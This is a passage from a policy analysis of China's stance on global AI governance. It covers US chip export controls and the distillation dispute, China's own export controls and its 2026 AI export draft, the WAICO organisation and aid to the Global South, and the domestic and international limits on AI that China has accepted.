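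- **No obstruction.** Other countries don't have to help, but they mustn't get in the way. The Initiative opposes groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Guo's comments in December 2026 belong here too. He criticised the abuse of export controls and the building of a "technological iron curtain" (科技铁幕).
- **A real chance to catch up.** Countries that are behind should get enough help to make the right usable. In the Initiative, Beijing calls for assistance to developing countries "to bridge the gap in AI". Zhang wanted them to "equally enjoy the development dividends brought by AI technology".

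A rule can be the same for all countries and still give some no chance to catch up. Suppose an agreement let anyone release a large AI model after paying $50 million for safety tests. A company with billions in revenue could pay, but the best laboratory in a poor country might have a budget of only $20 million. That laboratory couldn't release a large model, even though nobody had cut off its chips or put it on a blacklist.

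Negotiators could fix this in two ways. They could create a fund to pay for the tests, which would keep the same rule for every country but cost the richer ones money. Or they could exempt poor countries, which would help those countries catch up but give up the single rule. Climate negotiators have long argued over similar exemptions.

Beijing hasn't said which reading it would prioritize if it had to choose. Its sharpest language is about obstruction, which is also the reading that would burden China least. The white paper and the Initiative always pair equal rules with equal opportunities, so a country that offered Beijing only identical rules would offer less than those texts call for. China can demand a real chance to catch up as a developing country that lacks the best chips, but this reading is the most awkward for it because poorer countries can demand the same of China.

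## What does Beijing mean by technological hegemony?

Chinese officials seldom define technological hegemony, so the best guide to its meaning is the measures they are responding to when they use the phrase. Most of Beijing's complaints about obstruction concern one American policy, the export controls on AI chips.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets the performance threshold above which a chip needs an export licence and decides how readily to grant one. It refuses nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", but an exporter has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review".

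The first broad US export controls date from 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking machines, and items for supercomputers, according to National Law Review. They applied to all of China, so an American company needed a licence to supply these items to a hospital as well as to a weapons laboratory. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its hegemony in science and technology.

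One of the 2022 tests was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia got around it by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, or processing power relative to chip size, according to Mondaq. The same update also introduced a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buyer has its headquarters, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports. This second change has mattered more since. It meant a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in another country.

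Xi announced the 2023 Initiative one day later, probably too soon for its wording to be a response to this update.

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its AI Diffusion Rule. Its two main parts were a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on some advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying countries that accepted its security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

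This rule affected nearly everyone, and Beijing objected to it on everyone's behalf. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), the commerce ministry said the rule would harm companies worldwide, including American ones. The next day Guo Jiakun said that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", as Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025) reported. He also accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security to "maliciously suppress China", using an adverb that the English version of the 2023 Initiative leaves out.

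The Diffusion Rule never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements. That September, the administration tightened a different control when BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by one or more blacklisted firms. Cui points out in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China announced new controls of its own ten days later.

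BIS then loosened the chip controls in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, and of equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under its strict conditions, the users had to be non-military, the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory had to check every shipment before it left the United States.

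Remote use was the largest remaining gap. On 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the headquarters requirement from 2023 still applied, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. But that requirement covered chip sales, so a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

The rule of 16 November 2026 dealt with this gap by restricting exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). These data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS will review applications case by case, according to *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). BIS named Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as places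 with a high risk of diversion.

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for some of this access as 12 million TPP (total processing performance, BIS's rating for chips). An H100 is rated at about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Running at half speed, they would need about 40 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. A Chinese company could serve customers from a cluster that size but couldn't train a leading model on it.

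Both ministries replied on 17 November. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's term for a country applying its own laws to what foreigners do abroad. He also repeated, almost word for word, the January 2025 complaint about overstretching the concept of national security. The commerce ministry added that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

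### The distillation dispute

Developers can catch up in AI through distillation as well as through chips. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model, collects the answers, and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The new model can acquire some of the existing model's abilities with much less compute than the original developer used.

In early September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Castillo and Chan name Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT among the targets. China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September with a statement that comes closer to explaining what technological hegemony means than any of the replies about chips.

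Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the advisory further proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly" in AI. The ministry said that the United States wanted to keep its monopoly in computing power and data and to stop other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. On this account, a country that leads in chips becomes a hegemon when it also keeps others from catching up, first by refusing to sell them chips and then by forbidding them to learn from its models.

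The ministry also defended distillation, calling it a neutral and common technique and saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. The description of the technique is accurate, but the accusation concerns permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. Many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow almost any use, so an American company that distils such a model has its developer's permission. This weakens the ministry's charge of double standards. Its case would be stronger if it argued that the American prohibition is a private contract term, and that breaking it is a commercial matter for which sanctions would be disproportionate. It came close to saying this when it accused Washington of politicising "a normal technical and commercial issue".

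Six weeks later the ministry also objected to an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the ministry's "strong dissatisfaction". The order fits the charge of hegemony less well because it only limits which suppliers the US government uses. It may cost Chinese companies sales, but it leaves China's access to technology unchanged and doesn't obstruct its development.

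### Is national security overstretched?

The United States gives two main reasons for the chip controls, and Beijing's reply works much better against one than against the other.

The first reason is military, as BIS designed the controls to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. A chip that trains a customer-service model can also train one that picks targets or writes malicious software, and an exporter cannot reliably know how it will be used after delivery. If the risk is serious, controlling chips for all of China is crude but understandable. Beijing is in a poor position to deny the risk, because its own officials now cite AI-driven hacking as a reason to restrict exports.

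The second reason for the chip controls is to keep the United States ahead in AI. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Amodei called for continued controls in the essay that the foreign ministry rebuked. The controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

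Beijing uses "technological hegemony" to mean something very close to a policy of staying ahead by limiting a rival's access to chips. Washington and Beijing roughly agree on what the policy does but disagree about whether it is legitimate. Defenders of Washington's policy would say that AI may become so powerful that the lead is itself a matter of national security. Beijing answers that almost anything would then count as national security, since almost any industry that uses AI adds to a country's lead.

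The January 2026 change on H200s gives Beijing's argument some support. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and selling a rival the previous generation's product makes more sense for a country that wants to stay ahead than for one concerned only with military use. The conditions on users show, however, that BIS was still concerned about military use.

Trump's comments on the November rule also help Beijing's case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had disagreed about how quickly to act against a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting chips, and Trump explained that one of them "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blow-up". This suggests that the strictness of the controls depends partly on the state of US-China relations. But it is weak evidence that the security reason is a pretext, since governments often weigh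 real dangers against the cost of a quarrel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by ChinaTechNews.com, had the opposite complaint, calling the rule "the first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in a year and a half.

### China's own export controls

China was restricting AI exports before the United States introduced its chip controls. On 28 August 2020 the commerce ministry added AI technologies, including those that select content for individual users, to its list of restricted exports, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*.

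China's controls on minerals have had more effect abroad. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential for strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a Global Rift blog post. In April 2025 China began to require licences to export seven of them. On 9 October 2025 it added five more and extended its rules to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese materials or technology.

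The October rules are hard to reconcile with the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares them to two American rules on foreign goods, one for goods that contain a minimum share of US parts and the other for goods made with US technology. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, had already concluded that these American rules inspired Beijing to design its own versions. Washington had used the American rules to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China.

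| Chinese control | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals, 2024 | General ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Military users, 2024 | Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | In force |
| Rare earths, April 2025 | Licences for seven elements | In force |
| Rare earths, October 2025 | Five more elements, and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
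| AI technologies, October 2026 | 23 technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

Beijing explained its October 2025 rules partly as a response to Washington. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the American ownership rule of 29 September, as well as the risk that materials would be diverted. The ministry issued six detailed announcements within ten days of the American rule, which is a short time to write them, so it had probably prepared them earlier and was waiting for an occasion.

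The suspensions also weaken the claim that these controls serve national security. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the latest rare-earth extension as preserving part of a deal between Xi and Trump, and the extension expires on the same day as the two countries' trade truce. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese trade institute calls the pause on the minerals ban a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". Better trade relations shouldn't make a dangerous material safe to sell. The same objection applies to the American controls.

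China has also stretched the meaning of national security. In August 2026 it retaliated against American restrictions on foreign drones, routers and other equipment. Its response included an investigation into printers and copiers, the first national-security investigation under its foreign trade law, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre.

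### The October 2026 draft on AI

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The banned exports would include large models trained on China's most sensitive data. The ministries would restrict many others, including designs for some advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The consultation closed on 15 November.

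The tests for large models are the most interesting part for anyone thinking about a compute ceiling. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, the core technology of a model would be restricted if it meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights);
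- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Two Chinese ministries have proposed a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the same number the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used for closed models in its 2025 Diffusion Rule. The Chinese threshold would determine what a company may export, but would not limit the size of the models it may train. The ministries would still find it hard to apply the threshold without knowing how much compute a developer had used, and enforcing a compute ceiling would require the same information.

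China's commerce ministry says the draft revision is routine, targets no country and follows international practice. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and to keep tools for generating malicious code away from attackers. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes it as saying that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps and websites, and developers abroad could still connect their software to the models.

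Its best argument is that the controls would exempt technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 concludes that the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, even though both models exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also be exempt, although it ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit and would be restricted because Baidu has kept it closed.

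This is a real difference from the chip controls. A university in Kenya can download DeepSeek's model and keep it, whatever Beijing decides later, while an H100 has to be shipped. However, the exemption supports Beijing's case less than Beijing would like.

Beijing gives up nothing by exempting models that are already public, because it couldn't recall them anyway. New open releases aren't exempt, but they would get an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry describes as essentially "report and export" (即报即出). An interim registration requirement already applies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Licensing is only paperwork if it really is automatic, but it gives the government advance notice of releases and a procedure that it could later make stricter.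 Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

The American rule that Beijing condemned in January 2025 had a similar exception. Its control on model weights covered only closed models, so developers could publish open ones freely. The legal exemption therefore doesn't set China apart, though Beijing can claim that its companies have published more, and more capable, open models than American companies have.

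The commerce ministry also promised easier exports for capacity-building among members of WAICO. Beijing would call this development aid, but it also gives better terms to countries that have joined a Chinese-led group, as the Diffusion Rule did for America's friends.

Beijing's defence is reasonably strong on scope, since its AI draft is narrower than the American chip controls and leaves foreigners with a lot of Chinese technology. It is weak on principle, because both governments decide alone what their national security requires, apply the decision to buyers abroad, and relax it when talks go well. China's 2024 working paper on peaceful uses had already accepted that states may control exports for their security. That reduces the charge of hegemony to a complaint about degree. Beijing has a point there, because advanced chips matter more to a country's AI development than anything in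 the Chinese draft. But China has the stronger position in rare earths, and other countries could bring much the same charge against it.

### A limit that China never agreed to

The United States, China's main rival in AI, already limits Chinese developers' computing power through export controls. These controls have many gaps: China makes its own chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may approve sales of H200 chips, and Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad fairly freely until November 2026. But the limit applies to China and not to the United States, so it is more one-sided than either a common ceiling or a national freeze.

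Beijing will therefore want to know what happens to the export controls before it discusses any agreed limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Castillo and Chan interviewed, asked, if Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" If the controls stayed in place beside a common ceiling, China would face both, while the United States would face only the ceiling. Lifting the controls would remove Beijing's main grievance, but Washington would give up the tool it uses to stay ahead.

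## What does China offer the Global South, and what does it gain?

Capacity-building, China's term for helping other countries develop, use and govern AI, is the part of its position in which it offers help as well as making requests. The programme began in 2024 with a UN resolution that no country opposed, and two years later it had led to a new international organisation in Shanghai.

### From a resolution to a Group of Friends

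The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, on 1 July 2024. China drafted it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The United States joined the consensus to adopt it, as China had for an American resolution on safe AI that March. The Assembly asked richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI and the skills to use it. The resolution isn't binding, applies only to non-military AI and doesn't limit anyone's AI development.

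In 2021, by contrast, 53 countries voted against China's resolution on peaceful uses of technology. That resolution concerned technology that exporting countries were refusing to sell, whereas resolution 78/311 asked for voluntary help. Broad support for capacity-building is therefore weak evidence of how many countries would follow Beijing on a measure that required sacrifices from them.

In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York. The plan covers infrastructure, use in industry, training, data and safety. Its easiest promise to check was to hold ten training courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Wang also proposed a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, an informal group of interested UN delegations, which China chairs with Zambia. The group gives Chinese diplomats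 a regular meeting with those of developing countries, but it has no power over its members.

A year later, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic grouping, welcomed the resolution, the plan and the Group of Friends in a joint declaration, which gmt8press (2025) summarised. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives the opening of the text, which lists nine countries but not India, a full member. All nine, including China, later became founders of WAICO.

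### What WAICO is

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

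The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists more specific tasks: harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source software.

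Much less is public about how WAICO will operate. Xinhua reported in July that the agreement sets out an organisational structure, a decision procedure and membership rules, but described none of them. Neither Xinhua nor the foreign ministry explained who will fund it. An organisation that decides by consensus and relies on Chinese money would work differently from one with majority voting and fixed national contributions.

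Membership has grown a little. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 38 founding members.

According to the Reuters tally that Stan relays, 12 of the original founders are in Asia and 10 in Africa, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. That leaves almost no room for members from North America, Western Europe or the Pacific, and the United States and its main allies are absent. India is not among the founders that the foreign ministry, Reuters or the RCC named, which fits its absence from the 2025 declaration. Many guests could also have signed but didn't. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals,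 deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations had official representatives at the conference, which opened the next day.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Between those dates, China's foreign ministry was still speaking of bringing WAICO into operation.

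### Can WAICO restrict AI?

None of WAICO's published functions would let it forbid a training run, inspect a data centre or penalise a member. Xinhua's July report comes close to ruling out such powers. It calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints and limits" (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. The word "unnecessary" does not exclude every limit, since members could one day decide that one was necessary. But the sentence was meant to reassure governments considering membership, and it would be awkward for WAICO to impose ceilings on members after recruiting them this way.

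WAICO's work on standards could still be of some use to a ceiling, for example if its members agreed on a unit of compute.

China argues that a new body, WAICO, is needed because the existing ones leave out poorer countries. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued in November 2026 that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that governance is fragmented. The complaint about representation is fair, but fragmentation is an odd reason to found another organisation, particularly one that China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, places outside the UN system. Beijing says WAICO will support the UN. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global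 intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### What Xi offered in July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", and said that countries should help the South with capacity-building to avoid "new historical injustice in AI". He also asked them to oppose the overstretching of national security, the complaint his ministries make about American chip controls. He then made three offers to developing countries:

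- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years;
- centres for applying AI, to be developed with six groupings: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS;
- use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI, for 30 countries.

China's offer of 5,000 training places over five years comes to 1,000 a year. Split evenly among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, that would be seven or eight places each per year. This is enough to train some officials in a ministry, but far too few to staff an AI industry. The weather system may do more good per dollar, because a country can use storm warnings without having AI engineers.

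Xi did not promise chips, data centres or any sum of money, although Point 4 of the 2025 Action Plan had called for building computing power faster, especially for the Global South.

### Promises and delivery

Training is the easiest part of China's offer to trace. China Daily (2025) reported that the third Workshop on AI Capacity Building opened in Beijing on 20 October 2025, and that the foreign ministry described the series as carrying out both the UN resolution and the 2024 plan. Three workshops in a little over a year are well short of the promised ten, but other Chinese courses and seminars may count towards that total, so this doesn't show that China missed its target. A list of courses with attendance figures would show whether it did.

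China has also launched several institutions and schemes. WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* lists a Global AI Innovation Governance Center, an initiative on open-source cooperation and the MAZU initiative among the results of the 2025 conference. Fudan University started a visiting-scholar programme for the Global South at the 2026 conference, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference* (2026). Launches are easy to announce, so the joint laboratories in point 12 of the 2025 Action Plan would be better evidence if China published how many had opened abroad and what they were working on.

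China's record is thinnest on computing power. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, Bloomberg reported. The US government had just warned companies about using Ascend chips, which may explain the withdrawal. China also has few chips to spare, since its own developers want more than they have.

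China's largest contribution to AI in poorer countries is probably the models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download, which are not part of its aid programme. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. That estimate is almost a year old, but Microsoft sells a competing product and would have little reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's success.

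Users still need hardware to run free weights. The largest Chinese open models have more than 2 trillion parameters. Even when stored very compactly, at half a byte each, those parameters fill a terabyte of memory, which is more than the combined memory of 12 H100 chips. A university would need about $400,000 of chips to run a single copy, at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues used. Most users in poor countries will therefore run a smaller model, or reach the large one through an app or rented server that somebody else controls.

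### Why countries sign, and why China asks them to

One explanation is that developing countries want what China offers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks WAICO will appeal to countries that can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules written in institutions they didn't build. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, similarly argues that China's promise to protect countries from being excluded from the AI economy matters more to those without a leading laboratory, which is nearly all of them.

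Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. The RCC, six of whose members helped found WAICO, welcomed the organisation as a step towards rules that consider countries still building their digital capacity. Kazakhstan sent its AI minister to sign, Togo its minister for digital transformation and Indonesia its coordinating minister for the economy, which suggests that they are interested in the technology as well as in pleasing Beijing.

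Countries can seek China's help without choosing it over the United States. The national supercomputer that Kazakhstan launched in July 2025 runs on Nvidia's H200 chips. For a country in that position, the most valuable promise in Xinhua's account of WAICO may be that members can go on working with anyone else.

Market-building explains more of what China offers. Schaefer describes WAICO as a way of moving the Global South onto China's "AI stack", the combined package of its chips, cloud services, models and applications, and sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance to make other countries dependent on that stack. Chinese officials don't describe it that way, but they are fairly open about the commercial side. According to Xinhua, one of WAICO's three priorities is to match supply with demand (供需对接) and strengthen industrial cooperation. In AI, the supply will often be Chinese.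 Shared technical standards could also help Chinese suppliers, since a ministry whose systems follow Chinese specifications will find it easier to buy from China again.

This needn't be bad for the buyers. A cheap Chinese model that works is still useful to a rural clinic, and open weights make the clinic less dependent on the supplier than a subscription would. The risk grows if later versions are closed, or if the clinic relies on a Chinese cloud service that the supplier can switch off.

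The third motive is diplomatic support. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reported that observers saw WAICO as a response to the United States. Supporters in the General Assembly help China present its view of export controls as that of most of the world. But training people in AI probably wins Beijing few votes that it didn't already have. Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cuba, all founders of WAICO, co-sponsored China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2021, three years before the capacity-building plan existed. Brazil and Indonesia are more valuable recruits, because they are large democracies with good relations with both China and the United States.

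The three explanations are compatible but not equally strong. If China's main purpose were to relieve the shortage of compute, Xi's list would probably have included some. His offer was inexpensive and spread across every major regional grouping of developing countries, which suits a government that wants goodwill, a leading position in a new institution and future customers. Demand explains why countries accept the offer. So far 38 have signed, but Schaefer notes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology haven't done especially well, and she wants to see a broader range of countries before she believes that WAICO has real traction. Still, the signatures weaken Basu's observation, made before WAICO was founded, that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's push on AI.

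### What the coalition means for a compute ceiling

A national freeze would be worst for the countries that China says it is helping. Suppose a country of 30 million people has 200 H100s, or one for every 150,000 people. By Epoch AI's count, China has roughly one frontier chip for every 1,250 people. A freeze would make that 120-to-1 gap permanent, and the smaller country could never build the data centres that point 4 of the Action Plan recommends. The smaller country's situation would give Beijing a strong argument against a freeze. Beijing's own position would be awkward, though, because a freeze would permanently keep China behind the United States but ahead of nearly every other member of WAICO.

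Costigan observes that China's claim to belong to the developing world is becoming less credible as its economic power grows. If an agreement exempted developing countries from a limit on compute, as earlier treaties on other subjects have done, negotiators would have to decide whether China is one of them. The United States would be very unlikely to accept an exemption for its main rival. China could then insist on one anyway, or settle for an exemption that covers only countries with very little compute, which would help the Global South more and China less.

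If the smaller countries were exempt, American and Chinese companies could avoid the ceiling by building their new data centres there. Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO, are already on the American list of places with a high risk of chip diversion. The agreement could close this loophole by counting each chip towards the limit of the home country of the company that uses it, but the exempt countries would then lose much of the foreign investment that made the exemption attractive.

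A common ceiling on the size of training runs would bother these countries much less, provided it was high. At half speed, 200 H100s would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁷ operations, so a limit there would not constrain the country in the example. But the same cluster could reach the 10²⁴ limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about four months. Their draft would also require the country to keep its 200 chips at a monitored site. A government that had just acquired its first AI cluster might well see foreign inspectors as the kind of constraint that WAICO's founders promised to avoid.

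Even a high common ceiling would affect poorer countries indirectly. They mostly use models that others have trained, and if Alibaba and Moonshot couldn't train larger ones, the free models available to them would improve more slowly. But a ceiling would also let Chinese developers stop using compute for ever larger training runs, and some of it could go to serving users abroad.

China's partners could make a ceiling on computing power difficult to agree. The 2023 Initiative's consensus rule would let any one country, whether Togo or the United States, block it. An agreement that began with only the United States and China would avoid that veto, and nothing published about WAICO obliges China to consult the other members first. But China would face political pressure to explain why it had settled the matter without them. Xi has told these governments that AI should not be "a solo performance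 by a single country", and a deal between two countries would be open to much the same objection.

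## Which limits on AI has China accepted?

China has accepted limits on what AI may be used for, what it may produce for the public, and when a company may release it. It has also accepted the principle that humans must keep control of AI. It hasn't accepted a limit on the size of a model or the computing power used to train one. Only the domestic rules, which apply to companies in China, are legally binding. The international commitments are declarations and summit statements.

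| What the limit restricts | What China has accepted | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | A ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons (2018); human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Political |
| Content | Rules on what public AI services may generate (2023) | Binding in China |
| Deployment | Safety assessment and filing before many public services launch (2023) | Binding in China |
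| Loss of human control | Bletchley Declaration (2023); AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025); Xi's statement in Shenzhen (2026) | Political or advisory |
| Scale of development | No limit, though some texts use scale to decide who must register or apply for a licence | – |

### Weapons

As early as April 2018, at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, China's delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined these weapons very narrowly. A weapon counted only if, among other things, humans had no way to stop it once it had started, so the ban would not have covered an armed drone with a working off switch.

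The understanding on nuclear weapons is more recent and was reached at a higher level. Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul. The blueprint also included human control over nuclear decisions, so Beijing probably objected to something else in it, or to the format.

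The Lima understanding is one sentence long and has no means of verification. It leaves both countries free to use AI to detect missiles or recommend a response, and an officer with five minutes to approve that recommendation would still formally be in control.

### Content and release at home

China regulates chatbots and image generators mainly through the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other bodies brought into force on 15 August 2023. Providers must prevent their services from generating prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the state or promotion of terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a safety assessment and a filing with the regulator.

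A technical standard from February 2024 describes how a provider should test its service. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It tests the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions from a second bank, made up of questions it should not answer. To limit excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set of harmless questions.

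A company that ignores these restrictions can lose its service, but they apply only when a company offers a model to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train the largest model in the world for its own engineers without filing anything under these rules.

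Another set of rules does cover research. Ethics review measures that the science ministry and nine other departments brought into force in December 2023 require some projects to get a second review from outside experts. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and on highly autonomous decision systems for settings where they could endanger people's safety or health. China has therefore accepted limits on developing AI as well as on using it, but these limits depend on what a system is for, not on how much compute is used to build it.

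### Loss of control

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union at the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misused them or developers failed to make them follow human intentions. They gave developers a particular responsibility to test such models, but accepted that countries might regulate them differently. The declaration did not set a threshold or ban anything. In his speech at the summit, Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who represented China, repeated the claim that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI.

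At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not join their statement. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was among 16 companies that promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Of these Chinese commitments, this one comes closest to a promise not to train a model, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

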